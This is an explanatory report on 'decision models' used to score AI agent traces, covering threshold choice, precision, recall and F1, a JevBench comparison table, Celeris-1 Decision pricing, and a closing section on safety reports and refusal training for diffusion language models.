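A poorly calibrated model can still be useful if it gives higher scores to the right cases. In October, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) tested how well six models could find mistakes by an AI agent that handled apartment rentals. The test used 100 traces, or records of the agent's conversations and actions, that people had labeled as passing or failing. Failures included unsuccessful bookings and cases where the agent should have handed the conversation to a person. Each model estimated the probability that a trace contained a failure.

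The developer has to choose the threshold above which the software reports a failure. The models' APIs use 0.5 by default. Husain and Saha point out that a model could give every failure a score of 0.40 and every other trace 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would then separate them, but the default would find no failures.

They judged the results by precision, the share of reported failures that were real, and recall, the share of real failures that the model found. A lower threshold usually raises recall but also causes more false alarms. They combined the two measures in the F1 score:

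F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a model that reports 45 failures, of which 36 are real, has a precision of 80%. If there were 40 real failures in total, its recall is 90% and its F1 score is 0.85.

Husain and Saha wanted an automatic alert system to have precision and recall of at least 80%. OpenAI Decisions, Perplexity Decider and Liquid's d1-ultra could meet this standard with a suitable threshold, but Jev, Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash could not. OpenAI's model had the highest F1 score. A better threshold helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped the three models that met the standard.

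The test is too small to rank models that scored close together. If 40 of the 100 traces were failures, chance alone could move a recall of 80% by about 12 points in either direction. A threshold that suits one set of traces may also do worse on the next, so Husain and Saha recommend cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly chooses a threshold on four fifths of the examples and tests it on the rest.

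One comparison left out response time because it depended on factors the researchers couldn't control. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) includes response time in JevBench, a test of 21 systems on 534 decisions from September. All scores except cost have a maximum of 100.

| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 83 | 83 | $0.040 |
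| djev, built on DiffusionGemma | 88 | 65 | 91 | $0.026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 97 | 90 | 78 | $0.242 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 68 | 82 | $0.264 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are ordinary language models. Luna gave better answers than Jev and was better calibrated, but it cost six times as much. The difference in speed was small, so Jev's main advantage on this test was its price.

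The startup Maisa built djev on Google's diffusion model, and djev scored higher for speed than Jev. A diffusion model can fill several gaps in one pass, which might help when a request contains several questions. But the systems ran on different hardware, so the score doesn't show that diffusion made djev faster. Maisa also tested one request at a time, which favors diffusion models.

Results can vary with the task and the wording of the question. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) compares eight models on detecting false statements, judging other models' answers and routing requests between agents. It covers accuracy, response time, cost and how much the models' answers change with the prompt.

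### Celeris-1 Decision

Celeris seems to have joined this market too. Since October, the comparison site BenchLM has listed a model named Celeris-1 Decision at $0.04 per million input tokens. The name and price suggest that it is a decision model. Parikh's estimate implies that Jev costs about $0.042 per million input tokens, so Celeris probably set its price to compete with Jev.

The new model costs a fifth as much as Celeris-1 for input. If output is free, Parikh's 400,000 questions would cost $4, compared with $34 for Celeris-1. Celeris's customers would then have little reason to keep using Celeris-1 to choose a tool or give a score unless it were clearly more accurate.

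Decision models can't replace Celeris-1 for rewriting queries, because the answer has to be new text. They can do only part of field extraction. A decision model can classify a problem as "damaged", but it can't copy an order number unless the software first finds the possible numbers and offers them as options. A support system could use Celeris-1 Decision to choose the right team and Celeris-1 to write a short reply.

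It isn't clear whether Celeris-1 Decision uses diffusion. Its accuracy and calibration are also unknown, and both matter more than a small difference in price.

### Safety testing

Celeris does not appear to have published a safety report on Celeris-1. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic release reports with their main models, describing how they tested for harmful answers and misuse and what problems they found. Without such a report, a company that wants to use Celeris-1 with the public has to run its own safety tests. It should repeat them after updates, because Celeris has already changed the product considerably without changing its name.

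Diffusion also affects how developers train a model to be safe. An autoregressive model can learn to start with a refusal, which makes a harmful continuation less likely. A diffusion language model may settle words in the middle of an answer before the beginning, so it has to recognize harmful content at any position and in any pass. *A2D* (2025) presents a method that uses randomly masked text to train the model to produce an end-of-answer token wherever harmful content would otherwise appear. A model that writes in blocks completes the blocks in order, but it can still settle words out of order within each block.
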